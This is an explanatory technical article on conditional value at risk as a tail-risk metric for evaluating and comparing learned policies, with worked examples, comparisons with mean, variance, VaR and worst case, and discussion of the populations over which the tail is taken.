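# Conditional value at risk as a safety metric for comparing policies: what the lower-tail measure captures and what it misses

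## What is conditional value at risk, and how is it calculated for a policy?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases. If the fraction is 5%, CVaR is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, weighted by their probability. The measure comes from finance, where analysts wanted to estimate the losses an investment portfolio might suffer in bad times. Machine learning researchers now use it to judge how badly an automated decision-maker can perform, and whether a new one can safely replace the one in use.

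### Policies, runs and returns

A policy is a rule, usually learned from data by a computer, that chooses an action in each situation. A robot's control program is a policy, and so is a language model that answers prompts. A run (or "episode") is one complete use of the policy, such as one delivery by the robot or one question passed through a chain of language-model calls. Each step of a run may bring a reward, a number that scores what happened at that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, and a higher return is better.

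A policy's return varies from run to run. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model workflow that answers correctly on most runs but occasionally makes a severe numerical error, and a robot that reliably completes its task but on rare occasions enters a state that causes damage. Returns vary because of chance in the environment, and often also because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. A fixed policy therefore has a return distribution, which gives the possible returns and their probabilities. CVaR is calculated from that distribution alone.

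A small example from the same paper illustrates most of the definition. A policy fails outright (a return of 0) with probability 0.04, half succeeds (a return of 0.5) with probability 0.08, and fully succeeds (a return of 1) with probability 0.88, so its mean return is 0.92. Suppose that the policy already in use, which serves as the baseline for comparison, earns exactly 0.9 on every run. The new policy has a slightly higher mean, but the mean does not show that the new policy sometimes earns nothing, which the baseline never does.

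### The worst fraction

Calculating CVaR requires a tail level α, the fraction of worst cases to average, with values such as 0.05 and 0.01 being common. If all possible runs are ordered from the worst return to the best, the return where the worst α-fraction ends is the α-quantile, which the finance literature calls value at risk, or VaR. CVaR is the mean return of the runs up to that point.

In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss a bank's portfolio incurs in the worst cases, and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. In terms of returns, VaR is the best result within the worst fraction, and it stays the same however far below it the other results lie.

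The exact definition needs the quantile at every level and not only at α. For a random return X, let q(u) be the smallest value x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least u. Then

VaR_α(X) = q(α)

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

The second line is simply the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α. In the three-outcome example the graph of q is a staircase. It runs at height 0 until u reaches 0.04, at height 0.5 until u reaches 0.12, and at height 1 from there on. At α = 0.10 the VaR is 0.5. The CVaR is the average height of the staircase over its first tenth, where a stretch of 0.04 lies at height 0 and a stretch of 0.06 at height 0.5:

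CVaR_0.10 = (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3

The baseline policy always earns 0.9, so its CVaR is 0.9 at every tail level. Compared with the baseline, the new policy's mean is 0.02 higher, but its average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.6 lower.

### Outcomes that share one value

For a continuous distribution, where no single value has positive probability, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile. Many short descriptions define CVaR this way, but the definition gives the wrong value in the example. The outcomes at or below 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.12, so their mean, (0.08 × 0.5)/0.12, or about 0.333, is the average of the worst 12% of runs rather than the worst 10%. Counting only the outcomes strictly below the quantile is also wrong, because it includes only the outright failures, which have a mean of 0 and make up just 4% of runs.

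No set of whole outcomes has a total probability of exactly 0.10, so Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, divide the outcome at the cutoff. They write that CVaR "splits the atom", where an atom is a single value with positive probability. Of the 0.08 probability at return 0.5, 0.06 goes into the tail and 0.02 stays out. The paper also shows that CVaR is then a weighted average of the cutoff value and the mean of everything strictly worse. Here the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so CVaR is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, which is again 0.3.

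To calculate conditional value at risk at level α for any finite list of outcomes, we sort the returns from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches α, counting only as much of the last outcome's probability as is needed to reach α exactly. We then multiply each return by its counted probability, add the products, and divide by α.

The repair may look like bookkeeping, but the shortcut misbehaves badly as α changes. The table applies both calculations to the three-outcome policy.

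| Tail level α | VaR | Mean of outcomes at or below VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

As soon as α passes 0.12, the shortcut jumps from 0.333 to 0.92, the mean of the whole distribution, because the quantile is now 1 and every run lies at or below it. CVaR rises without a jump. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that when the cutoff is split in this way, CVaR is always continuous in α and never falls as α grows. The split also makes CVaR coherent, meaning that it meets a set of consistency requirements for risk measures that the shortcut can violate.

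The shortcut of averaging all returns at or below the α-quantile is least accurate when each run simply passes or fails. Suppose a run returns 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Bourigault and colleagues note that CVaR is then 1 − p/α if p is below α, and 0 otherwise. With a failure rate of 2% and α = 0.05, failures make up two-fifths of the worst 5% of runs, so CVaR is 0.6. The shortcut gives 0.98, the overall success rate, because the α-quantile is 1 and every run is included in the average. This case comes up often because coarse scoring scales are common in tests of learned policies.

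The results at both ends of the table hold in general. At α = 1, the worst fraction is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR moves towards the worst possible return, and it reaches that return before α gets to 0 if the return has a positive probability. In the example, every α up to 0.04 gives a CVaR of 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove the corresponding result for losses. If returns have no lower limit, CVaR falls without limit as α goes to 0. The choice of α therefore determines where between the average and the worst case a policy is judged, and a CVaR can't be interpreted without it.

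### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definitions above require the quantile first. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced for losses removes that step. The *Journal of Risk* published the paper in 2000. For returns the formula reads

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α }

Here b is a trial cutoff, and the shortfall (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return X falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average over the whole distribution.

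We can check the formula on the three-outcome policy at α = 0.10. With a cutoff of b = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5 in 4% of runs and zero in the others, so the average shortfall is 0.02 and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.3. It gives 0.15 at b = 0.25, 0.25 at b = 0.75, and 0.2 at b = 1. The maximum is 0.3, which matches the earlier figure and occurs at the VaR.

This works because the expression in the braces never exceeds CVaR and reaches it when b is the α-quantile. For any b, the mean of b − X over the worst α-fraction of runs is b − CVaR. Setting the negative terms to zero cannot lower that mean, and neither can adding shortfalls from outside the worst fraction. Hence E[(b − X)⁺]/α is at least b − CVaR, so the expression is at most CVaR. The two are equal when b is the α-quantile, because no run inside the worst fraction then lies above b and no run outside it lies below, so neither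 step changes the mean.

The first paper proved the formula only for distributions without jumps and left the general case to a 2002 follow-up, which showed that the formula gives the version of CVaR with the split cutoff. The follow-up also reported that no such formula exists for the means at or beyond the cutoff. At α = 0.12 in the example, every b between 0.5 and 1 is a maximiser, so the quantile could be placed anywhere in that range, but the CVaR is 0.333 for every choice.

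This result explains much of the measure's popularity. The expression is concave in b, so a search can't get stuck on a false peak, and an optimiser can adjust b and the decision together. When Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to divide money between a US share index, government bonds and small-company shares, the task reduced to linear programming, which is routine to solve. This convenience depends on the loss being a convex function of the decision, as it is for the weights in a portfolio. The loss is not guaranteed to be convex in the parameters of a neural network, but the formula still gives the right CVaR for any fixed policy.

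### Obtaining the return distribution of a policy

In a portfolio problem the distribution of outcomes is often given, but a policy's has to be calculated, because rewards accumulate over many steps and each action changes what can happen next. If the probabilities of every reward and every next situation are known, the calculation can work backwards from the end of the run, as Bourigault and colleagues describe for runs of a fixed maximum length. With no steps left, the remaining return is 0. With h steps left, the calculation considers each action the policy might choose and each reward and next situation that might follow. For each combination, it takes the distribution of returns from the next situation with h − 1 steps left and shifts it by the reward. It then combines the shifted distributions, weighting each by its probability. At the first step, this gives the return distribution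 of the whole run, and the CVaR formula can be applied to it.

In a small example, a run has two steps, and each step pays a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance. The returns 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At α = 0.6, the worst 60% of runs are the 25% that return 0 and another 35% that return 1. CVaR is the average return of those runs, 0.35/0.6, or about 0.583.

Adding up the CVaRs of individual steps would be a mistake. The worst 60% of a single step has a mean reward of 0.1/0.6, about 0.167, so two steps add up to 0.333, well below the true figure. Only the distribution of the total reward accounts for the fact that a good second step often follows a bad first one.

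Longer runs can produce very many distinct returns. In that case, Bourigault and colleagues store the probabilities on a fixed grid of return values. When a return falls between two grid points, they divide its probability between those points. The CVaR computed from the grid differs from the true CVaR by at most the number of steps times the widest gap in the grid, so a finer grid is more accurate but requires more computation.

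Often nobody knows the probabilities of a policy's returns, so the evaluator has to run the policy and record the returns. The natural estimate of conditional value at risk, which Acerbi and Tasche describe in their 2001 paper, is to sort the recorded returns and average the lowest α share of them. With 200 runs and α = 0.05, the estimate uses only the ten lowest returns, which is a small sample for making a decision.

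### Names and signs

The literature has several names for CVaR and uses some of them for other quantities as well. Acerbi and Tasche prefer "expected shortfall" because they think "conditional" belongs to the shortcut, the expectation conditional on falling at or below the quantile. Their 2002 paper proves that expected shortfall, as they define it, is the same as CVaR. "Average value at risk" and "superquantile" are also synonyms. Privault's (2024) lecture notes define "tail value at risk" as an average of quantiles, which makes it CVaR, but older work gives a similar name to the mean at or beyond the cutoff. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper listed "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as synonyms for CVaR. Their second paper separated the terms because other writers had used each for a slightly different quantity. When many outcomes are tied, the formula behind a reported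 figure identifies the quantity more reliably than its name.

The sign is the other source of confusion. Finance and engineering usually work with losses, where higher is worse and the dangerous tail is the upper one. They state a confidence level such as 0.95 and average the losses beyond it. Work on policies usually starts from returns, with a small α and the lower tail. To convert, write the loss as L = −X and the confidence level as β = 1 − α. Then

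CVaR_α of the return X = −(CVaR_β of the loss L)

A loss CVaR of 12 at the 0.95 level is a return CVaR of −12 at α = 0.05. If the cost is a constant minus the return, as when an error score equals 1 minus the success score, the return CVaR is that constant minus the cost CVaR. In the three-outcome example, the error scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the worst tenth has a mean error of 0.7, so the return CVaR is again 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Acerbi and Tasche combine the two conventions. They use profits and a small α but reverse the sign of the result, so a positive expected shortfall means a loss. To convert their measure to a return CVaR, change the sign and keep the same α.

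When a paper does not specify whether CVaR is calculated on returns or losses, comparing it with the mean usually shows which, because CVaR cannot be above the mean for returns or below the mean for losses.

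## Why use CVaR rather than the average, the variance, a quantile or the worst case?

An evaluator who knows a policy's return distribution could report the average, the variance, VaR or the worst case instead of CVaR. All four are more familiar than CVaR, and each is better for some purposes. Small examples show where each one fails.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose one delivery policy earns 50 on every run, and another earns 100 on 95% of runs and loses 800 on the other 5%. The second has the higher average, 55, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −800. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average.

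A designer can correct the ranking by exaggerating the penalty for the rare loss. Setting it above 900 brings the second policy's average below 50, but the penalty then no longer measures the damage. Majumdar and Pavone warn that careless "cost function hacking" of this kind can make a robot behave irrationally.

The average has advantages over CVaR. An estimate of it uses every run, and the averages of the individual steps add up to the average of the whole run, which is not true of CVaR. A planner who knows the probabilities can therefore use linear programming to maximise average reward under a limit on average cost, as Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. When losses are small and runs are many, good runs offset bad ones, and the operator's actual result per run is close to the average.

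The worst case ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose one policy returns 100 on every run except one in a million, when it returns −1, and another returns 0 on every run. The second has the better worst case, although the first has a CVaR of about 99.998 at α = 0.05. The first policy's worst case would still be −1 if that result came up on every third run. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose only goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". But the worst case requires only a list of possible outcomes, so it can be used when nobody can put probabilities on them. Majumdar and Pavone accept it for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a planned path.

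### The variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Evaluators who use it usually subtract a multiple of it from the mean return. The table adapts an example from Majumdar and Pavone with four equally likely disturbances. Each return is 5 minus the cost in their example.

| | Returns under the four disturbances | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
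| Second controller | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.25 | 0.6875 | 1.5625 |

The first controller does better under one disturbance and equally well under the others, yet it has the lower score. Variance squares each result's distance from the average, so an unusually good result counts against a policy just as an unusually bad one does.

CVaR cannot produce this reversal at any α. However, it reflects the improvement only when α is above 0.75, because the worst three-quarters of outcomes are identical for the two controllers. That is a good reason to report the mean next to the CVaR.

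Variance is also a poor guide to the tail unless the shape of the distribution is known. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated walking robot to keep its battery use under a limit, which typically lay about six standard deviations above the mean. If battery use were normally distributed, the robot would exceed the limit about once in a billion runs. It did so in about 0.2% of runs, roughly two million times as often.

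Variance does limit the probability of a large shortfall, whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that a return falls at least λ below its mean with probability at most σ²/(σ² + λ²), where σ² is the variance. At six standard deviations below the mean, the bound is 1/37, or 2.7%, which is far above the observed 0.2%.

### The quantile, and the two-deployment example

VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, so it can rank the more dangerous of two policies first. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, written here as returns, one controller returns −1, −2 and −3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A second returns −1, −1.99 and −10 billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 their VaRs are −2 and −1.99, so VaR ranks the second controller higher. CVaR ranks the first higher, because their CVaRs are about −2.67 and −6.7 billion.

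This insensitivity can be useful when an evaluator can count the large losses but not measure them, because estimating VaR requires only the count. An estimate of CVaR also depends on the sizes of those losses, so a single wrongly recorded one can ruin it.

VaR has a further fault that appears when policies run side by side. Consider two independent deployments, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. Both fail with probability 0.0016, and exactly one fails with probability 0.0768. The worst 5% of cases contains all the double failures and 0.0484 of the single ones, so the average loss there is

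(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

The table gives the results as returns, and adds a pair of deployments that always fail together.

| | One deployment | Independent pair | Pair that fails together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% | 4% |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | −80 | −103.2 | −160 |

A reviewer who uses VaR to approve the deployments one at a time finds no loss in either, but the pair has a VaR of −100. With a hundred such independent deployments, the chance of at least one loss is about 98%.

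The last column is more worrying for anyone who runs many copies of one policy. If a shared flaw makes both copies fail together rather than independently, VaR improves from −100 to 0, even though each failure now loses 200. CVaR worsens from −103.2 to −160, exactly the sum of the two copies' separate values. So CVaR, unlike VaR, reflects the fact that the tail is less severe when failures are independent.

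### The coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone explain them through an imaginary agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover the robot's losses. For policies compared by a score where higher is better, such as return CVaR, the properties are as follows.

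- Monotonicity: if one policy earns at least as much as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a fixed amount to the return of every run adds the same amount to the score.
- Scaling: doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: running two policies together is no riskier than the sum of their separate risks. For a score, the combined return must score at least as high as the two separate scores added up.

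VaR satisfies the first three properties but fails subadditivity, as the two deployments show. The mean minus the variance fails monotonicity, as the two controllers show, and it also fails scaling and subadditivity. It does satisfy translation, because adding a constant to every return raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone mistakenly list it as failing translation.

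CVaR, the average and the worst case all have the four properties. Coherence therefore rules out variance and VaR, but it isn't enough to choose CVaR over the other two. The evaluator still has to decide how much of the tail should count.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should assess risk with coherent measures, because a robot using an incoherent one can make choices that nobody would defend, such as picking a controller that is never better than the alternative. They think regulators may one day prescribe approved measures, and point to banking, where the Basel Committee's 2014 guidelines replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk.

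They acknowledge that their argument is weaker for some tasks than for others. Subadditivity rewards diversification, which makes sense for two robots or two errands. But a humanoid robot's cost may combine its torso tilt with its gaze error. The robot cannot do one without the other, so it's unclear what their separate risks would mean. The argument also starts from costs in money. When returns are grades for answers, it is less clear that doubling them or adding them across deployments means anything.

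### CVaR as an average under changed probabilities

CVaR has a second definition, the dual form, which connects it to errors in the evaluator's assumptions. Multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/α, choosing the factors so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the lowest expected return that any such reweighting can produce:

CVaR_α(X) = min E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

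The policy from the previous section fails with probability 0.04, half succeeds with probability 0.08 and otherwise succeeds. At α = 0.10, a reweighting may raise each probability at most tenfold. The least favourable one raises the probability of outright failure to 0.40 and gives the remaining 0.60 to half success. The expected return is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the CVaR found earlier. In general, the expected return is lowest when the worst outcomes get the largest permitted factor until the probabilities sum to 1. Those outcomes make up the worst α-fraction, so their average is the CVaR.

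Majumdar and Pavone describe a theorem that every coherent risk measure is an average under the least favourable distribution in some fixed set. The set contains only the original distribution for the ordinary average, and every distribution over the possible outcomes for the worst case.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the dual form to runs of many steps. A hypothetical opponent can multiply the probability of each next situation by some factor, but the product of the factors along any sequence of situations may not exceed 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent can make one bad event four times as likely and the next five times as likely, but cannot make both 20 times as likely. The lowest expected return the opponent can force equals the CVaR. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training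 method on this equivalence.

A policy with a good CVaR therefore keeps a good average if conditions shift within the budget, but its tail can still get worse. If any outcome may become twice as likely, the CVaR at α = 0.05 under the new conditions can fall as low as the original CVaR at α = 0.025, because the factors 2 and 1/0.05 = 20 multiply to 40, which is 1/0.025.

The guarantee also doesn't cover events that have zero probability under the original distribution, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. If an evaluator models a delivery robot only on dry roads, reweighting can't add ice. At α = 0.05, reweighting can raise a probability of one in a million to at most 20 in a million, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of season that makes such an event common.

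Lu and Yi construct their set of alternative distributions differently, so that it can include events missing from the data. They limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies to each candidate distribution. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Even if an action led to the same situation in every observation, a limit of 0.05 allows candidates that give other situations a total probability of up to 4.9%. The limit gets smaller as observations accumulate. But an event can enter the calculation only if somebody listed it as a possible situation.

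Evaluators who want to guard against modelling errors in the tail can take the lowest CVaR over a set of possible environments, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) does. This test is stricter than plain CVaR, and its value depends on which environments are in the set.

### When a limit on failures is better

CVaR requires a number for how bad each failure is, and sometimes any such number is arbitrary. Suppose a robot wrecks itself on 2% of runs and otherwise gets a return of 0, and approval requires a CVaR of at least −100 at α = 0.05. The robot passes with a CVaR of −60 if the designer scores a wreck as −150, but fails with a CVaR of −400 if the designer scores it as −1,000.

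A rule that at most 5% of runs may end in a wreck avoids the problem. Majumdar and Pavone agree that such limits, known as chance constraints, suit yes-or-no events like collisions, and object to them only where failures differ in severity. For pass-or-fail returns, the failure rate is more informative than CVaR, which is 0 at α = 0.05 whether the policy fails on 5% of runs or on 50%.

Tangri and Calliess argue for a hard limit of this kind wherever deployment requires a bound on catastrophic failure. They limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to limiting the VaR of the cost. A CVaR limit with the same threshold and tail fraction is stricter. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is below the threshold, then the lowest cost among them, the VaR, must be below it too. A CVaR limit is therefore a cautious substitute for a failure limit,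 but it rejects some policies that meet the failure limit.

Training a policy to stay within either limit can be hard. Tangri and Calliess set the permitted failure probability at 2% in three simulated tasks and trained each method from 30 random starting points. The table shows how often the average failure probability over the second half of training stayed within the limit.

| Training method | Walking with a limited battery | Navigation around hazards | Crossing an icy grid |
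|---|---|---|---|
| Direct limit on failure probability (CPO) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| CVaR limit (CVaR-CPO) | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Limit from mean and variance (Canary) | 100% | 87% | 87% |

Canary replaces the failure probability with the bound from Cantelli's inequality. The CVaR limit should in theory have been more than strict enough, so its poor results come from training rather than from the criterion. At 2%, the CVaR estimate depends on a few extreme runs, and its variance relative to the square of the quantity being estimated grows in proportion to 1/α. Canary's estimate uses all the runs, provided that most of them incur some cost. Canary was more reliable, but it earned less reward than CVaR-CPO in all three tasks, and the evidence comes from its inventors' own versions of the benchmarks. Still, the variance can evidently be useful for enforcing a limit, even though it ranked the two controllers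 wrongly.

Lu and Yi handle the same limit by tracking how much of a cost budget remains. Each run starts with the full budget, each step subtracts its cost, and a backward calculation gives the probability that the budget runs out. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, they prove that their method needs close to the least data any method could need. The proof assumes a solver that can find the best policy within the limit, which may take a very long time.

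### Spectral measures and entropic value at risk

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. CVaR is the special case that gives weight 1/α to quantile levels up to α and zero to the rest. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses such measures to limit the costs of trained policies. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail levels. For instance, an equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.10 gives the three-outcome policy a score of 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.61. Because it includes the mean, this mixture also distinguishes the two controllers that have the same CVaR. But the evaluator must justify a whole set of weights instead of a single α.

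Entropic value at risk also uses the least favourable reweighting of outcomes, but it allows more reweightings than CVaR does. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones to ln(1/α), whereas CVaR limits the factor on each outcome. Every reweighting allowed for CVaR meets the divergence limit, so for returns the entropic value is never above the CVaR at the same α. For one deployment with a 4% chance of losing 100, it is about −97 at α = 0.05, compared with a CVaR of −80. Like CVaR, it is coherent and gives no weight to outcomes of probability zero. The similarly named "entropic risk" is a different quantity, which fails scaling and subadditivity.

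## The worst fraction of what: runs, training datasets, possible environments or people?

So far, the worst fraction has been a share of one policy's runs. Researchers also compute CVaR over the policies that a training method produces, over the environments that fit the available data, or over the tasks or people that a policy serves. A "5% CVaR of 0.8" therefore has no definite meaning until its author names the population and explains how to score each member.

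### One hundred trained policies

Suppose a developer trains 100 policies with the same method, and each run returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the first case, 99 policies succeed on every run and one fails on every run. In the second, every policy fails on 1% of its runs. The mean return over all runs is 0.99 in both cases. The table gives the CVaR at α = 0.01 for three populations.

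| Population | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of all policies, pooled | 0 | 0 |
| The 100 policies, each scored by its mean return | 0 | 0.99 |
| The runs of a single policy | 1 for 99 policies, 0 for the other | 0 for every policy |

Failed runs make up exactly 1% of the pooled runs in both cases, so the pooled CVaR is the same for both. The training-level CVaR (second row) differs. In case one, the worst 1% of policies is the one that always fails. In case two, every policy has a mean return of 0.99, so the worst policy is no worse than the others. In case one, the episode-level CVaR (third row) depends on which policy the developer happens to pick.

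The two cases need different remedies. In case one, the developer can find the faulty policy by testing each policy once. In case two, all the policies are equally good, so the developer has to change the training method or arrange a fallback for failed runs. If the developer picks one policy at random and installs it on 1,000 devices, there is a 1% chance in case one that every device fails every time. In case two, about ten devices fail in each round if failures are independent.

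The pooled CVaR is never higher than the training-level CVaR at the same α. In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest average that any permitted reweighting can produce. For training-level CVaR, a reweighting can multiply each policy's probability by up to 1/α, which multiplies the probability of all that policy's runs by the same factor. All of these reweightings are also permitted for the pooled runs, along with many others, so the pooled minimum is at least as low. For the same reason, averaging the runs within each environment, or within each person's use of the policy, before taking the tail can only raise the CVaR or leave it unchanged.

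### Runs of one fixed policy

Episode-level CVaR measures the risk from randomness that remains when both the policy and the environment are fixed. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this randomness internal uncertainty, and other writers call it aleatoric uncertainty. More data makes the CVaR estimate more precise but does not make the outcomes less variable.

This figure is useful to an operator who has already chosen a policy, or to a passenger about to get into a particular car. It does not average across runs, but the return adds up the rewards within each run, so a delivery that earns 60 and causes 50 worth of damage has the same return as an uneventful delivery that earns 10.

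### Policies trained on different data or with different seeds

Training-level CVaR measures uncertainty about what training will produce, which depends on the data the developer happens to collect and on random choices during training, controlled by a number called the seed. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) used it in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* to compare methods for improving on a baseline. They generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's expected return, then repeated this procedure 100,000 times. Their 1% CVaR is the mean of the expected returns from the worst 1,000 "runs", where a run is one repetition of the whole procedure.

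Training-level CVaR is useful to someone who wants protection against a single bad result of training and must choose a training method without being able to test each policy thoroughly before use. This happens because developers often install a policy on many devices at once and cannot quickly replace it, and because in crop management or clinical tests the outcome may take years to appear. The measure averages each policy's bad runs with its good ones, which is why it is 0.99 in case two.

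That averaging requires many runs per policy. If a tester ran each of the 100 policies in case two only once, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would fail. If any did, the estimated training-level CVaR would be 0 instead of 0.99, because the tester would have mistaken an unlucky run for a bad policy.

### CVaR during and after training

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR to several populations. Two of its measures track changes within one training run, which matter when a system keeps learning while people use it. Short-term risk is the CVaR of the changes in performance from one evaluation to the next. Long-term risk is the CVaR of the drawdown, the fall from the highest performance so far. If performance goes from 50 to 45 and then to 40, each short-term change is −5 but the drawdown reaches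 −10, so long-term risk can detect a slow decline made up of small drops.

A third measure, risk across runs, is the CVaR of final performance across separate training runs. The fourth is the CVaR across repeated runs, or "rollouts", of a fixed policy after training. Chan and colleagues note that this fourth measure can reflect randomness in training as well as in the environment, and suggest holding one source constant to separate them. Otherwise, the result is close to the pooled figure in the example.

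One study trained five algorithms for simulated robot control 30 times in each environment, and ran each final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both ranked relatively poorly on the measures taken after training. An algorithm that trains reliably can therefore still produce policies whose runs vary a lot. The comparison rests on few policies, since the worst 5% of 30 training runs is one and a half runs. A second comparison, on Atari games, used only five training runs per algorithm, so any tail below 20% consists of the single worst run.

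*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) leaves unclear whether its CVaR is taken over evaluation episodes or training runs. The authors trained policies to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 training runs per experiment and 1,000 evaluation episodes. The paper describes its risk measure as CVaR over runs of a trained policy, but its formula applies CVaR to a set of mean returns, using the same symbols as for the means of separate training runs. At the paper's tail level of 0.05, the worst fraction is 50 of 1,000 episodes under the description, but little more than one of 25 policies if the symbols keep their earlier meaning.

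### Environments consistent with the data

Outside a simulator, a developer usually has one dataset and cannot draw thousands of others, but can ask which environments could have produced it. Bayesian methods give each possible environment a prior probability, then update these probabilities with the data to get a posterior distribution. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a CVaR over such a distribution by finding the policy's expected return in each environment and then averaging these returns over the worst α-fraction of environments.

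For example, suppose the data leave a 95% probability that a policy's mean return is 0.9 and a 5% probability that it is 0.4. The CVaR over environments at α = 0.05 is 0.4. If more data reduce the probability of the bad environment to 1%, the CVaR rises to

(0.01 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.9) / 0.05 = 0.8

The uncertainty here is about which environment is the real one, and is called epistemic or parametric uncertainty. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, stress that this risk comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. But the policy may still turn out to be poor. If the bad environment is the real one, more data will raise its probability towards 1 and lower the policy's average over environments towards 0.4.

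Measuring the worst fraction of possible environments suits a developer who has to choose a policy before trying it, or decide whether the existing data are sufficient. But this measure averages the runs within each environment, which hides the bad ones. A mean return of 0.9 could come from a policy that earns 0.9 every time or from one that fails completely on one run in ten.

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) calculate how quickly the resulting caution fades. When data are plentiful, their formula implies that a 5% tail lowers the estimated average value of what follows each step by about 2.06 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so quadrupling the data halves the reduction. Song and colleagues use a quantile instead of CVaR and raise its level as learning proceeds, because a learner that stays cautious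 may never explore enough to find the best policy.

Wang and Zhou apply CVaR again at every step, as if someone redrew the environment from the posterior each time. This can give a much lower value than applying it once to the whole run. Suppose a robot crosses two bridges and earns 1 for each sound one. Each bridge independently has a 5% probability of being unsound. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of each crossing is 0, so the step-by-step value of the trip is 0. But the probability that both bridges are unsound is only 0.0025, and in the rest of the worst 5% of cases one bridge is sound. The CVaR of the whole trip is therefore 0.0475/0.05 = 0.95.

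The step-by-step version is popular partly because a planner can optimise it by working backwards from later situations to earlier ones. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study measures applied once, to the expected return across possible environments. They prove that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and meet a monotonicity or continuity condition, only the average, the worst case and the best case allow working backwards, which rules out CVaR. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that finding the policy with the best CVaR over environments is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently, although Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of the CVaR problem as unknown. Evaluating a single policy is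 much easier. The evaluator draws environments from the posterior, finds the mean return in each and averages the lowest α share.

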